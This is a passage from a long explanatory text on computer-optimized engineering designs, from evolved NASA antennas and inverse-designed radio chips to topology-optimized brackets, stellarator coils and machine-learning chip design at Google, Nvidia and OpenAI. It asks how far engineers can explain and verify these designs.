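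The team also compared pairs of antennas, since each satellite carried one on its top and one on its bottom. On a mock-up of the satellite, two helixes achieved 38 per cent efficiency, a helix with an evolved antenna 80 per cent, and two evolved antennas 93 per cent. These are the team's own comparisons, and the measured patterns published with them come from an evolved antenna with a different label from the one that flew. The difference is still large, and the team's explanation concerns the antenna as a whole. They say that high gain over a wider range of angles lets the satellite send data at full speed more of the time and may reduce the power it needs.

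### An evolved antenna with recognizable parts

The same group was also evolving an antenna for a planned communications satellite, TDRS-C, and the result looks quite different. The engineers restricted the search to a *crossed-element Yagi*. A Yagi is the usual rooftop television aerial, a row of bars along a boom. The transmitter drives one bar, and the others pick up its wave and re-emit it with delays that make the waves reinforce one another in the forward direction. In the crossed version, crosses replace the bars, which allows circular polarization. The search could vary the antenna's length (between three and four wavelengths) and the size and spacing of the crosses.

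The search used about 25 million evaluations across three stages. It began with about 150 evolutionary runs of up to 50,000 evaluations each. A second procedure then improved the best design from each run, and the 23 best of these went on to a third stage. One design exceeded the specification. The team checked it with a more accurate simulator, adjusted it slightly and built it, and the measurements largely agreed with the simulation. The original plan called for two kinds of element, one that only received and one that both transmitted and received, but the evolved design met both specifications.

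Any antenna engineer can say what the crosses on the finished antenna are for, even though nobody could follow the search's 25 million evaluations. The search happened to settle on the exact spacings, but the engineer knows roughly what would happen if one of them changed. The low signal leakage to the sides also made sense, although the score did not include it. The specification limited this leakage, and Linden and colleagues attribute the low level to the high gain in the forward direction.

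Evolution by itself does not make an antenna hard to understand. The Space Technology 5 wire is obscure and the Yagi is clear because the engineers let the search bend a wire freely only in the first case. Bird and Layzell had suggested that this kind of restriction gives up any benefits of unconventional designs. Nobody ran an unrestricted search for comparison, so what the restriction gave up here is unknown.

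### Radio chips that resemble QR codes

The same question came up on a much smaller scale at Princeton University. Graduate student Emir Ali Karahan and his professor, Kaushik Sengupta, worked with colleagues including Uday Khankhoje of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras on chips for *millimetre waves*, the short radio waves used in 5G phones and car radar. They published the work in *Nature Communications* in December 2024.

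At these frequencies the metal that connects the transistors matters as much as the transistors. The wavelength is short enough that a strip of metal on the chip stores energy, delays the signal and radiates, so designers shape the metal carefully to pass the signal from one stage to the next. By convention they start from a template, usually a symmetrical one such as a coil or a pair of coupled lines, and adjust its dimensions. In the abstract of a talk announced by the IEEE Solid-State Circuits Society, Sengupta argues that there is no reason to think this approach is optimal.

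His group uses *inverse design*, which starts from the desired behaviour and computes a structure that produces it. A search over grids of metal and empty squares needs no template, but scoring the candidates takes a long time. If solving Maxwell's equations in full for one candidate took five minutes, scoring a thousand would take about three and a half days, and a search may need far more than a thousand.

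A neural network avoids this problem. Engineers simulate a large set of patterns once, then train the network to predict the simulation's result from the pattern. This *surrogate model* gives results almost instantly, so a search can use it to test many patterns. The method is now common. *Surrogate-Based EM Design of RF and Microwave Components*, a systematic review from 2026, found that designers mostly use surrogates inside optimization, and mostly for antennas and filters.

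A surrogate adds a new source of error because the network's predictions are only approximate, and the errors differ from pattern to pattern. A search for the best predicted score will tend to drift towards patterns whose scores the network overestimates, as Feldt's program drifted towards landings that overflowed the simulator's arithmetic. Engineers can catch this by running the full simulation on the few finalists and then measuring the chip.

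Some such check is clearly needed. Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'* reports that many of the algorithm's designs did not work, and quotes Sengupta as saying that there are pitfalls "that still require human designers to correct". The article compares the failed designs to the "hallucinations" of chatbots but does not explain how they failed, so the surrogate may or may not be to blame. The chips that the team manufactured performed better than existing designs.

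Sengupta returned to the subject in June 2026 in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Toohey (2026), in *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, quotes him as saying that one amplifier's layout "looked more like an arbitrary pattern or perhaps a QR code" than the usual symmetrical structures. By then the system trained by exploring possible designs on its own, much as the program AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, then took about six minutes to produce a layout ready for manufacture. Toohey reports that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency, but this claim comes from the people who made them.

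A machine that takes six minutes per layout could produce 240 in a day. Simulating, manufacturing and measuring them would take far longer, so people's attention shifts from drawing chips to choosing which ones to test.

The University of Southern California has reported results similar to Princeton's. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026), from its engineering school, USC Viterbi, describes algorithm-designed amplifiers for car-radar frequencies with a power efficiency of over 30 per cent. A newer low-noise amplifier from the same researcher, which boosts weak incoming signals, covers the bands that 5G uses and 6G may use. According to the school, it reaches a performance that conventional methods have not. Both universities are describing their own work, but because two groups have working chips, the result is unlikely to depend on the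 habits of one laboratory.

### Light instead of radio waves

Photonic chips guide light through tiny channels and obey the same equations as antennas, but at much shorter wavelengths. *Advancing statistical learning and artificial intelligence in nanophotonics inverse design*, a 2021 review, explains that designers turned to optimization because designing by intuition requires either a brute-force search, which takes a lot of computation, or simplifying the problem until a person can handle it.

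Early inverse design in photonics used ordinary numerical optimization. The reviewers complain that the information gained during each search was usually lost, so the search for the next component had to start over. A neural network trained on many components retains some of that information and can reuse it. But it stores the information as millions of numerical weights, which do little to help a designer understand what a particular notch does.

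Light responds to details that may be smaller than a factory can print reliably, and if the finest features come out rounded, the component differs from the one simulated. Engineers therefore have to give the optimizer a minimum feature size or check the design against the factory's likely errors. The antenna team took similar precautions when they varied the joint angles slightly during scoring and gave up branches. Engineers can do all this without knowing why the shape works, but they need to know what the factory can make.

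### How much the engineers understood

Both main teams could describe their designs exactly, predict how a given design would behave, and then measure its behavior. The failed designs suggest that the Princeton team's surrogate model predicted behavior less reliably than a full simulation would.

| Design | Can its makers explain its features? | Can they change it safely? |
|---|---|---|
| Space Technology 5 antenna | Overall behaviour, and why four arms fail overhead, but not the bends | They evolved a new antenna |
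| TDRS-C antenna | Yes for the role of the crosses, less so for exact spacings | Probably, for small changes |
| Princeton radio chips | Largely not, by Sengupta's account | People correct faults, and the software can generate a new layout |

When the orbit changed, the antenna team revised the requirements and ran the search again instead of editing ST5-3-10. By their own symmetry argument, no edit that kept its four arms could have worked. If a search takes hours and a test campaign takes weeks, searching again may be a good substitute for understanding what can be changed. It works less well for a device already in service, because a new shape needs new tests.

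Press coverage tends to conflate several kinds of ignorance. The introduction to the Live Science article says it is unclear how the chip designs "were produced", but the article goes on to explain that people specified the behaviour they wanted and a program searched for a structure that delivered it. Sengupta was describing the finished structures, which he said "look randomly shaped" and which humans "cannot really understand". In the same press release, reproduced by MathWorks, Khankhoje said only that the devices "run counter to the usual rules of thumb and human intuition". This is a weaker claim, because a device can break every rule of thumb and still have an explanation that someone could find.

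NASA's *Evolved Antenna*, a web page for the public, attributes the antenna's odd shape to the fact that most human designers "would never think of such a design". That is probably right, but it doesn't show that a designer couldn't work out how the finished antenna functions. The antenna papers describe no attempt to do so, and the press accounts of the chips mention none either. Thompson and Layzell spent a great deal of effort on one small circuit and explained most of it. The antenna papers support the claim that the antenna's makers did not explain its bends, but they don't establish that nobody can.

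Engineers also understand conventional designs less well than the headlines imply. According to the Live Science article, a human-designed wireless chip is often so complex that no one fully understands it, and engineers work by trial and error from what succeeded before. Their templates have a long record of working, and much of the confidence that people credit to understanding comes from that record. A newly generated pattern of metal squares has no such record, so its makers have to rely on the simulation and the measurements from the first chip.

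## Can engineers explain and build the shapes of computer-optimized parts?

Nobody had a theory that could predict what a good pattern of metal squares on a radio chip would look like, but structural engineers have had a theory of the lightest possible frame since 1904. It predicts many of the branching shapes that their software now produces. Both the theory and the software require a list of the loads the part will carry.

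### From an even block to a truss

A topology optimization program can give a cell any density from empty to solid, but a half-dense cell corresponds to nothing a workshop can make from solid metal. The most common method, *solid isotropic material with penalization* (SIMP), makes such cells a bad bargain. It sets the stiffness of a cell with density x to

E(x) = E_min + x³(E₀ − E_min)

where E₀ is the stiffness of the solid metal and E_min is a tiny value, such as a millionth of E₀, that keeps the equations solvable where cells are empty. A cell at density 0.5 uses half the material of a solid cell but supplies only an eighth of the stiffness. The optimizer still minimizes the compliance c under a limit on material, as for the jet engine bracket. To choose which cells gain material, it works out how much c would fall if a cell e became slightly denser:

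−∂c/∂xₑ = 3xₑ²(E₀ − E_min) uₑᵀk₀uₑ

Here uₑ is the vector of displacements of the cell's corners, and k₀ is the stiffness matrix of a cell of unit stiffness, so the product uₑᵀk₀uₑ measures how strongly the load deforms the cell. The program moves material from cells with low values to cells with high values. A filter averages each density with those of its neighbours within a set radius, which helps prevent very thin features. The two-dimensional program in *A new generation 99 line Matlab code for compliance Topology Optimization* (2020) does all of this in 99 lines, and extending it to three dimensions takes few changes.

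A small cantilever, a beam fixed to a wall at its left end with a weight on its right end, illustrates the procedure. The beam has four layers stacked vertically, each with thickness 1 and a single density. In bending, a layer contributes 1/12 + d² to the stiffness, where d is the distance from its centre to the middle of the beam. Each outer layer therefore contributes 2.33, seven times the 0.33 from each inner layer. In this example, material may fill at most half the beam, each density may change by at most 0.1 per step, and the units make the compliance equal to 1 divided by the total stiffness. E_min is small enough to ignore.

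| Step | Density of outer layers | Density of inner layers | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.21 |

A completely solid beam would have a compliance of 0.19, so half the material gives nearly the same stiffness. But the calculation assumes that the two outer strips bend as one beam. With nothing between them they would bend separately, and the compliance would be 6, or 28 times as high. A program that works with individual cells accounts for this when it solves for the displacements, so it keeps some material in the middle, usually as diagonal struts. An engineer can explain the result the same way as a roof truss. The weight stretches the top strip and squeezes the bottom one, and the diagonals keep the strips from sliding past each other.

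### What Michell's theory predicts

In 1904 the engineer A. G. Michell asked which frame of bars would carry a given load with the least material if no bar could exceed a certain stress. The simplest case fits in a few lines. Two bars run from a wall to a weight P at a distance L, one sloping up and one sloping down at the same angle α. Each carries a force P/(2 sin α) and has a length L/cos α. If σ is the permitted stress, the bars together need a volume of

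V = PL/(σ sin α cos α)

V is smallest, at 2PL/σ, when the angle is 45 degrees and the bars meet at a right angle. At 30 degrees the frame needs 15 per cent more material.

If the wall is too short for bars at 45 degrees, adding bars can save material, and adding others can then save a little more. *On the forces that cable webs under tension can support* (2018) explains that the number of bars can grow without limit during such an optimization, so there may be no best frame with a finite number of them. Michell allowed the limit as a solution, which consists of two families of curves that cross at right angles. According to *Structurally optimized shells* (2019), the bars in this limit follow the directions of greatest stress in the material, and each is loaded to its maximum. *The Plateau Problem of Michell Trusses and Orthogonality in Springs* (2025) proves that bars of different types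 meet at right angles at any point where no load acts.

*Michell trusses in two dimensions as a Gamma-limit of optimal design problems* (2017) proves that in topology optimization of flat parts, minimizing compliance becomes a version of Michell's problem as the permitted weight approaches zero. An engineer who sees curved ribs crossing at right angles in a light, flat bracket can therefore explain why they are there. *Shape optimization of light structures and the vanishing mass conjecture* (2021) points out that in three dimensions the optimum can also contain plates. The prediction is less direct in that case. Most real brackets are three-dimensional and not especially light, so the theory explains their general pattern better than their details.

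Niels Aage of the Technical University of Denmark and his colleagues optimized the inside of a full-size aeroplane wing using about a billion cells, more than a hundred times as many as anyone had reported before. *Giga-voxel computational morphogenesis for structural design* (2017) describes a design that resembles the bone in bird beaks, with features from tens of metres down to millimetres. The team estimated that it would cut the wing's mass by 2 to 5 per cent and save 40 to 200 tonnes of fuel per aeroplane each year. In the magazine Cosmos, Aage said the wing would be very hard to build with current technology, but he hoped that parts of it, such as its curved and diagonal ribs, would give structural engineers new ideas.

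An engineer has to interpret a design to use it in this way, picking out the main load-carrying members and drawing a simpler structure that keeps them. *TopWing*, the slides on the project by Aage, Sigmund and colleagues (2016), includes "Interpretation" as a step. An optimized design that resembles bone is more plausible, since bone also has to be stiff and light, but the resemblance doesn't show what a particular strut is for.

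### Small changes, different shapes

*Visualization of topology optimization designs with representative subset selection* (Perry, Keshavarzzadeh and colleagues, 2020) studied optimized cantilevers that differed in load height, load angle and filter radius. When the load acted at a shallow angle, the material gathered into one central beam. As the angle grew steeper, more small connecting members appeared, until the part looked like a lattice. Perry and colleagues report that small changes in the settings can produce radically different designs, and that even experts find this hard to anticipate.

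Engineers can explain how the shape changes with the angle of the load. A load at a shallow angle mostly pushes or pulls along the beam, and one thick bar handles that well. A steeper load bends the beam and calls for separated strips with struts between them. Engineers would find it much harder to explain why one design has nine struts and its neighbour has eleven.

One cause is the penalty on intermediate densities, which can leave the optimizer at a design that is better than similar designs but not the best overall. Suppose the search for the four-layer cantilever starts with the outer layers at a density of 0.2 and the inner layers at 0.8. The formula multiplies each layer's value by the square of its density, which gives 7 × 0.04 = 0.28 for the outer layers and 0.64 for the inner ones. The optimizer therefore moves material inwards and stops with two solid layers in the middle and a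 compliance of 1.5, seven times that of the good design. Programs commonly start with the material spread evenly, which avoids this result, but with millions of cells there may be other poor designs at which the optimizer can stop.

Settings in the software also shape the part. According to the working guide for NASA's evolved structures programme, a finer grid can produce more members and a stiffer part that is harder to machine. In *TO-Agents*, Stewart, Chen and Ahmed (2026) had language models adjust the optimizer's settings to make a cantilever look like a branching tree, only because a designer had asked for that appearance. In 60 per cent of trials, the system produced at least one design that matched the request. To explain why the finished cantilever branches as it does, a person would need to look at the request as well as the loads.

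### Loads that nobody listed

The more closely a part fits its listed loads, the less material it has anywhere else. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Consequence-Guided Clarification*, illustrate this with two springs that share one unit of material. A spring with a share x has a stiffness of x³. Suppose the first spring carries a force of 0.04 and the second a force of 0.64. The best split is 0.2 and 0.8, and the compliance is

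0.04²/0.2³ + 0.64²/0.8³ = 0.2 + 0.8 = 1

If the two forces swap places, the compliance of the same design rises to 51.2. An even split is safe under both loads, but its compliance is 3.29 in each case, more than three times that of the best design for either load.

The same thing happened in a simulated cantilever. Yang and Wang optimized it for a load at the middle of its free edge, then moved the load down to 35 per cent of the edge's height. Its compliance became roughly 2,000 times that of a design made for the new position, and at 20 per cent of the height it was roughly 17,000 times. The ratios are so large because the load was placed on empty cells, which keep only a millionth of the stiffness of metal, so they show little more than that there was no material where the load was applied. When Yang and Wang required a solid strip two cells thick along the loaded edge, the excess compliance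 fell to 4.2 and 14.3 per cent, respectively. An engineer who suspected that the load might move could have added that strip without understanding the rest of the part.

A slender strut under compression can also *buckle*, or suddenly bow sideways, even under a load that is on the list. Replacing one round strut with four thinner ones of the same total cross-section leaves the stiffness under compression unchanged, so a compliance calculation gives the same result for both versions. But a strut's resistance to buckling grows with the square of its cross-sectional area, so each thin strut has a sixteenth of the original's resistance, and all four together have a quarter. Optimizers that spread material over many fine struts, which is optimal in Michell's theory, therefore tend to produce designs that buckle more easily, unless cross-members brace the struts or the problem includes a buckling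 limit.

Compliance also does not measure *fatigue*, the growth of cracks under repeated loading. Cracks tend to start where stress is highest, perhaps at one sharp corner beside a bolt. Compliance adds up deformation over the whole part, so changing one corner hardly affects it.

Engineers can deal with uncertain loads by optimizing for several at once, but a weighted sum of the compliances can hide one poor case behind several good ones. A *robust* formulation controls the worst case, for example by finding the smallest z for which

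Cₜ(x)/Vₜ ≤ z for every case t

where Vₜ is the compliance of the best design found for that case alone. Dividing by Vₜ prevents a case that is difficult for every design from dominating the result. Both methods need a list, though, and neither protects against a load that is missing from it. Limits on stress and buckling have to be added separately. Some interactive tools let an engineer thicken or merge members by hand, and Stewart and colleagues cite one, which lets users draw their own internal pattern, as having improved resistance to buckling.

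### Designs from incomplete instructions

Loads are often missing because whoever wrote the instructions never stated them exactly. Yang and Wang tested how much this matters on 36 examples from research papers, each with a detail left unspecified, such as the position of a load or the width of a support. They listed the plausible complete versions of each problem, 134 in all, and computed a design for each version. They accepted a design only if, for every version that remained possible, its compliance was at most 5 per cent above the best they had found for that version.

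In 26 of the 36 examples, the design for the most obvious version of the problem failed in at least one other version. Some failures came from how the problems were set up, including loads that fell on empty cells and supports at a single point. Three examples passed once Yang and Wang added a shared solid region around the possible load points, and 20 still failed after they also removed the single-point versions. An engineer who fills a gap in the instructions without saying so is therefore taking a real risk, although the examples came from research papers and the rate in industry may differ.

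Asking about every open detail took 188 questions across the 134 cases. Checking the obvious design against the remaining versions first, and asking only when it failed, took 117. The full method, which could also choose other computed designs, took 105. Trying a robust design before asking anything reduced the number to 75. Each question avoided required about 4.6 extra optimized designs, and the answers were simulated and always correct. A design can also pass every version on the list and fail badly on one just outside it.

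The computer's own checks give little protection against a misread problem. In their other 2026 study, in which a language agent turned written briefs into specifications, Yang and Wang planted faults in correct specifications. The automatic rules caught 145 of the 148 faults they were meant to detect, but only 21 of the 226 that changed the intended problem. One wrong specification that the agent itself delivered as finished led to a part with 164 per cent more compliance than the part from the correct specification, and another left effectively no path for the load to reach the supports. Letting the agent ask questions fixed every error, but 45 of its 59 questions were about briefs that were already complete.

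### Drawing and making the part

An optimizer outputs a set of cells that someone must turn into a part. At NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, Ryan McClelland's *evolved structures* programme uses commercial software that automates much of this work. McClelland's *Evolved Structures Guide for GSFC Applications* describes what engineers should do before and after using the software.

Engineers first record every requirement and its source. They also mark surfaces and empty spaces for the software, including the metal around each bolt and room for a wrench. Launch loads enter as accelerations on the masses that the part will carry. In the guide, components of 5 and 10 kilograms, plus 20 per cent for the part itself, total 18 kilograms, for which a standard curve gives an acceleration of 32 g. Each axis gets its own load case, and because the analysis is linear, the load's direction along the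 axis doesn't affect the stiffness results. A buckling check has to consider both directions, however, because reversing a load turns stretched struts into squeezed ones. According to the guide, Goddard has not yet explored the software's buckling limits well, although the designs generally pass a separate buckling check afterwards.

Engineers use their judgment at several steps. They adjust the target mass until the design "looks good", in the guide's words. The software's rebuilt surface can be lumpy, so a person may turn nearly round struts into true cylinders, delete stray surfaces and add spare mounting holes. The edited part differs from the one the software optimized, and the guide requires a new, more detailed stress analysis after any change, since the coarse grid misses stress peaks near the bolts. Specialists examine flight parts further. Engineers also use the software to find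 good load paths. They leave a large area available for bolts, run the optimization, and put the bolts where thick members form.

The programme's best-documented part is a bracket that holds a 1.35-kilogram mirror assembly on EXCITE, a balloon-borne telescope. The bracket had to survive 10 g vertically and 3 g sideways, keep clear of the light path and have a lowest vibration frequency above 100 hertz, with a target mass of 0.2 kilograms. McClelland (2022), in *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing*, compared the software's designs with four attempts by two expert engineers over two days. The software needed half an hour of one engineer's time and about an hour of computing. Its designs for milling and 3D printing achieved 740 and 885 hertz per kilogram, against 240 for the best human design that could be manufactured with modest changes. Their peak stresses were seven and nine times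 lower, respectively. McClelland runs the programme, and the comparison covers only one bracket, but the margins are large.

Tests on the finished brackets matched the predictions of vibration better than those of strength. The lowest frequency was within 3 per cent of the calculated value on all three brackets that the team vibrated. But the brackets generally failed at loads more than 200 per cent above the prediction, and the milled bracket was stronger than the printed ones, although the analysis had predicted the opposite. McClelland suggests that the analysis relied too heavily on the stress at single points and that the data for the printed metals were less accurate. The errors were on the safe side, but they show that an engineer could know the part's stiffness accurately and still have only a rough idea of when and where it would break.

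McClelland argues that unusual shapes add no risk, because the usual analysis, inspection and testing still apply. His argument is most convincing for milled parts, which are made from a standard alloy and have surfaces that an inspector can reach. He was surprised that the organic shapes were easy to mill, and only one application, a titanium mount about 600 millimetres long, needed printing. Printed metal can vary in strength between suppliers, its surfaces are rougher, and workers have to remove temporary supports by hand. NASA requires extra inspection and testing before printed parts fly.

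Printing can also produce hollow, bone-like members that no milling tool could cut, which McClelland counts among its main advantages. Inspectors cannot see or touch the inside of these members, where a rough patch could start a crack, so they may need X-ray scans. A shape that is clear in the computer file can therefore be hard to check in metal. *Evolved Structures* (McClelland, 2024) reports that by 2024 NASA planned to use such parts on missions including Dragonfly, a craft that will fly on Saturn's moon Titan.

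### Magnet coils with a measurable field

Fusion researchers have built optimized shapes on a much larger scale. A *stellarator* confines a plasma, a very hot gas of charged particles, in a ring-shaped magnetic field. The field has to twist as it goes around the ring, and most of the twist comes from the shape of the magnet coils. Designers first search for a field that should hold the plasma well and then compute coils that would produce it. The coils bend in three dimensions, and every coil affects the field throughout the machine, so the purpose of a single bend is as hard to isolate as the purpose of a single rib.

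The twisted coils of the National Compact Stellarator Experiment (NCSX), at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, had to be made and positioned very precisely. Costs and delays grew during construction, and the US Department of Energy cancelled the project in 2008 before the machine was complete. The cancellation is evidence that such shapes are hard to build, but it is little evidence of whether the design would have worked, because no one ever tested the machine's full magnetic field.

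After Wendelstein 7-X was completed in Greifswald, Germany, its physicists compared its magnetic field directly with the design. They sent a thin beam of electrons along the field lines in the empty vessel and moved a fluorescent rod through it. The rod glowed wherever the beam struck, and a camera recorded the points. In a good field, the points form nested closed curves. The measured curves closely matched the computed ones in shape and position.

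Engineers cannot check a bracket in as much detail. Its lowest vibration frequency is a single number that depends on the whole part, whereas the map of the field shows where in the machine an error lies. The physicists also understood what the field was supposed to do, so they could judge the coils by the field without knowing the reason for each bend. The map could not show how well the field would hold a plasma, so they had to run the machine to find out.

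## Who understands a chip whose layout or logic was produced by software?

Like the physicists at Greifswald, engineers who design computer chips have for decades relied on parts they could not explain individually. A large chip has billions of transistors, and a person who looked at one every second would need about 32 years to get through a billion. Software chose nearly all of their positions, and nobody can say why a particular one sits where it does. Engineers accept such chips because they understand the upper levels of the design and have tools that check the lower levels against the upper ones.

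### Four levels of a chip

Engineers first decide on the *architecture*, which covers the chip's processing units and memories and how data moves among them. They then write the *logic description*, usually as register-transfer level (RTL) code in a language such as Verilog. The code specifies what happens to each piece of data at every tick of the chip's clock. *Logic synthesis* software translates it into a list of *gates* and the connections between them. Gates are small circuits that each compute a simple function such as AND, and they come from a library of ready-made designs called *standard cells*. Finally, placement and routing software positions the cells and draws the wires, which produces the *physical layout*, the shapes that the factory prints.

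One line of RTL that adds two 64-bit numbers can become several hundred gates. The engineer who wrote the line can explain it but may never look at the gates. Specialists study parts of the layout, such as crowded regions and paths that are too slow, but mostly where a tool has reported a problem.

This division of labour depends on restrictions like those Thompson removed when he evolved his tone detector. Standard cells switch fully on or fully off, and the clock gives every signal time to settle before the next step reads it. As long as the signals settle in time, their voltages in the meantime don't matter, so engineers can reduce most of the physics to a list of conditions and have software check them all.

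### What the sign-off checks compare

*Sign-off* is the final set of checks that a chip design must pass before manufacture. The main ones are these:

| Check | What the software compares |
|---|---|
| Equivalence checking | The function of the gates with the function of the RTL code |
| Static timing analysis | The time a signal needs on each path with the time the clock allows |
| Signal integrity analysis | The disturbance that neighbouring wires cause with what the circuit tolerates |
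| Power integrity analysis | The voltage drops and currents in the supply wires with their permitted limits |
| Layout versus schematic | The transistors and connections in the drawn layout with those in the gate list |
| Design rule checking | The widths and spacings of the printed shapes with the factory's limits |

Static timing analysis shows how such a check can replace an explanation. Suppose a clock ticks every 1,000 picoseconds. A signal takes 50 picoseconds to leave one storage element, 720 to pass through the gates and 110 to travel along the wires, and it must reach the next storage element 40 picoseconds before the tick. These add up to 920, so the path has 80 picoseconds to spare. The software does this sum for paths across the whole chip without input data, and repeats it for hot and cold chips and for slow and fast transistors. An engineer who reads the result can know that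 the path is fast enough without knowing why the routing software ran a wire the long way round a memory block.

None of these checks compares the RTL code with what people wanted. If the code adds two numbers where the specification calls for subtracting them, the synthesis tool will produce gates that add, and the design can pass every check in the table. Engineers look for such mistakes separately, by simulating the code, proving properties of it and reading it. Software that produces only a layout leaves the human-written RTL unchanged, while software that writes the RTL changes the reference that all the lower levels have to match.

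### Google's machine-placed blocks

The best-known attempt to improve the layout with machine learning is about placing *macros*, large ready-made blocks such as memories, among the standard cells. Human specialists traditionally did this by trial and error over several weeks. There are about 10^298 ways to place 100 macros in 1,000 possible positions, even before considering their different sizes.

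Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, published in *Nature*, treated the task as a game. A neural network reads the list of blocks and connections and puts the macros on a grid one at a time. A conventional method then places the standard cells in clusters around them. Only at the end does the network receive a score, which has the form

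reward = −(wirelength + λ × congestion + γ × density)

where λ and γ are weights. Wirelength is an estimate. For each group of cells that must be connected, the program draws the smallest box around them and adds its width to its height, so cells at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 5) count as 3 + 5 = 8. Congestion estimates how many wires compete for the same space, and density how tightly the cells are packed. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network to raise the score, and a network trained on earlier blocks can start a new one with some experience. Google reported layouts, produced within hours, that matched or beat those of its human experts, and used the method for its own AI chips, the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs).

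Other specialists disputed the result. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt parts of the method that Google had not released and compared it with other tools on public designs. Their *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* found that human experts, a commercial tool and simulated annealing (a much older search method) generally did better. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, argued in *The False Dawn* that the *Nature* paper used weak comparisons and withheld data that others would need to check it.

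Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego team had not trained the network on earlier blocks, had used far less computing power, had stopped training too early and had chosen designs unlike modern chips. They also pointed out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. Google has an equally clear interest in the outcome. Andrew Kahng had written an approving commentary on the Google paper for *Nature* in 2021, then co-wrote the San Diego assessment and retracted his commentary.

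The objections about training are reasonable, since a method that learns from experience should be given some experience. But Google showed its best results on its own confidential designs, so outsiders could not repeat the comparison. It is therefore still disputed whether the method beats the best alternatives, although Google's use of it shows that it produces layouts good enough to manufacture.

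Both sides had deep expertise, and they argued about baselines, computing budgets and test designs. Neither tried to settle the matter by explaining what made a particular layout good. A macro in an odd position may shorten a hundred wires and lengthen a thousand others, and the net effect is clear only after complete placement and routing. Experts had the same difficulty with human layouts. Nobody needed to resolve it to know whether the chips would function, because layouts from any source go through the same sign-off. Sign-off establishes only that a layout is acceptable, so a better one may exist.

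### Adders that are correct by construction

Nvidia's researchers used reinforcement learning one level up, on the arrangement of gates inside an adder. The difficult part of adding two binary numbers is the carry. At each position i, the circuit computes whether the two bits create a carry (gᵢ = aᵢ AND bᵢ) and whether they would pass on a carry from the right (pᵢ = aᵢ XOR bᵢ). Two neighbouring groups of positions combine by the rule

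(G, P) ∘ (G′, P′) = (G OR (P AND G′), P AND P′)

where the unprimed group is the one on the left. The combined group produces a carry if its left part creates one, or if its right part creates one and the left part passes it on.

The grouping doesn't change the answer, just as 2 + 3 + 4 gives the same total whichever pair is added first, so the designer can choose any grouping. For 64 bits, combining the positions one after another takes 63 combining units and 63 steps. A textbook arrangement takes 192 units but only 6 steps. Many others lie in between, and the best choice depends on how the gates and wires behave in a particular manufacturing process.

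*PrefixRL* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that starts from one such arrangement and adds or removes a combining unit at each step. If a change breaks the arrangement, another routine repairs it. A synthesis tool then turns the result into gates, and the program earns a reward for reducing area and delay. The adders it found were smaller than equally fast ones from a commercial tool, and Nvidia says it has used circuits designed this way in its Hopper graphics processors.

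An engineer can explain a good deal about these adders despite their irregular patterns. Each unit computes whether a range of positions produces a carry, and the grouping rule guarantees that every legal arrangement adds correctly. Explaining why this pattern is smaller than a similar one is much harder. People could understand the evolved Yagi antenna for much the same reason, since they had limited the search to parts whose jobs they already knew. Unlike the choice of an antenna type, the limit on the Nvidia search also guaranteed a correct design before the search began.

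### Unnecessary bits in a Google circuit

AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary search system from Google DeepMind, changes the code itself, using a language model instead of random mutation to propose the changes. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) reports that Google applied the system to the Verilog of a heavily optimized arithmetic circuit used for matrix multiplication in a TPU. The system found a rewrite that removed unnecessary bits.

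A reviewer can follow this kind of change. For example, the sum of four 8-bit numbers is at most 4 × 255 = 1,020, which fits in 10 bits. If a circuit reserves 12 bits for it, two of them are always zero and the designer can delete them. TPU engineers checked that the modified circuit still computed the same function, and Google included it in a forthcoming chip. The proposal was written in the language that hardware engineers already use, which Novikov and colleagues count as an advantage. They also say that the synthesis tools would have made this saving on their own, so the case is better evidence of a workable way to review such edits than of a large gain.

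### What the models changed in Jalapeño

OpenAI's Jalapeño, a chip for running trained language models, took this kind of editing much further. OpenAI (2026) announced it in June with Broadcom, the chip company that turned the design into silicon. Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026) reports that a team averaging fewer than 100 people went from the first RTL code to manufacture in nine months, and from an initial architecture to the first chip in under 20 months.

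Engineers wrote many parts in XLS, an open-source tool first developed at Google that takes hardware described in something close to ordinary programming code and converts it to Verilog. They could ask a model to analyse, modify or write a piece of the design and then check the result. According to OpenAI, the last models they used, internal forerunners of GPT-6 Astra, could work on the Verilog directly.

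In *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, OpenAI describes changes to the two main computing units. In the vector unit, which manages and carries out parallel tasks, the savings came from floating-point adders and multipliers, number-format converters, and circuits that combine many values into one or compute special functions. In the matrix unit, they came from adders, multipliers and low-precision dot-product circuits, which multiply pairs of numbers and add up the products. One redesigned multiplier used about 15 per cent less cell area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. A redesigned adder also used about 15 per cent less cell area but still took two cycles.

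The models also looked for better ways to divide calculations into *pipeline stages*, the steps between one clock tick and the next. Circuits have to store intermediate results at the boundary between stages, so the position of the boundary affects their size. For example, a multiplier typically reduces its work to two long numbers and then adds them. If the numbers are 64 bits long, a boundary before the final addition stores 128 bits, and a boundary after it stores only 64. But moving the addition into the earlier stage lengthens that stage, and the design may then fail timing analysis. Chip engineers already know this trade-off, but the models can try it in more places than a small team has time for.

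OpenAI's team estimates that the changes reduced standard-cell area by about 13 per cent in the vector unit and 10 per cent in the matrix unit. Infobae reports that a presentation at the Hot Chips conference gave the same 10 per cent figure for certain matrix units, measured against a design that people had already optimized. These are OpenAI's own estimates, and the company has an obvious interest in favourable results. The saving for the whole chip must be smaller, because memory and other parts take up space too. If the standard cells of the matrix unit filled a quarter of a chip, a 10 per cent cut would free 2.5 per cent of it.

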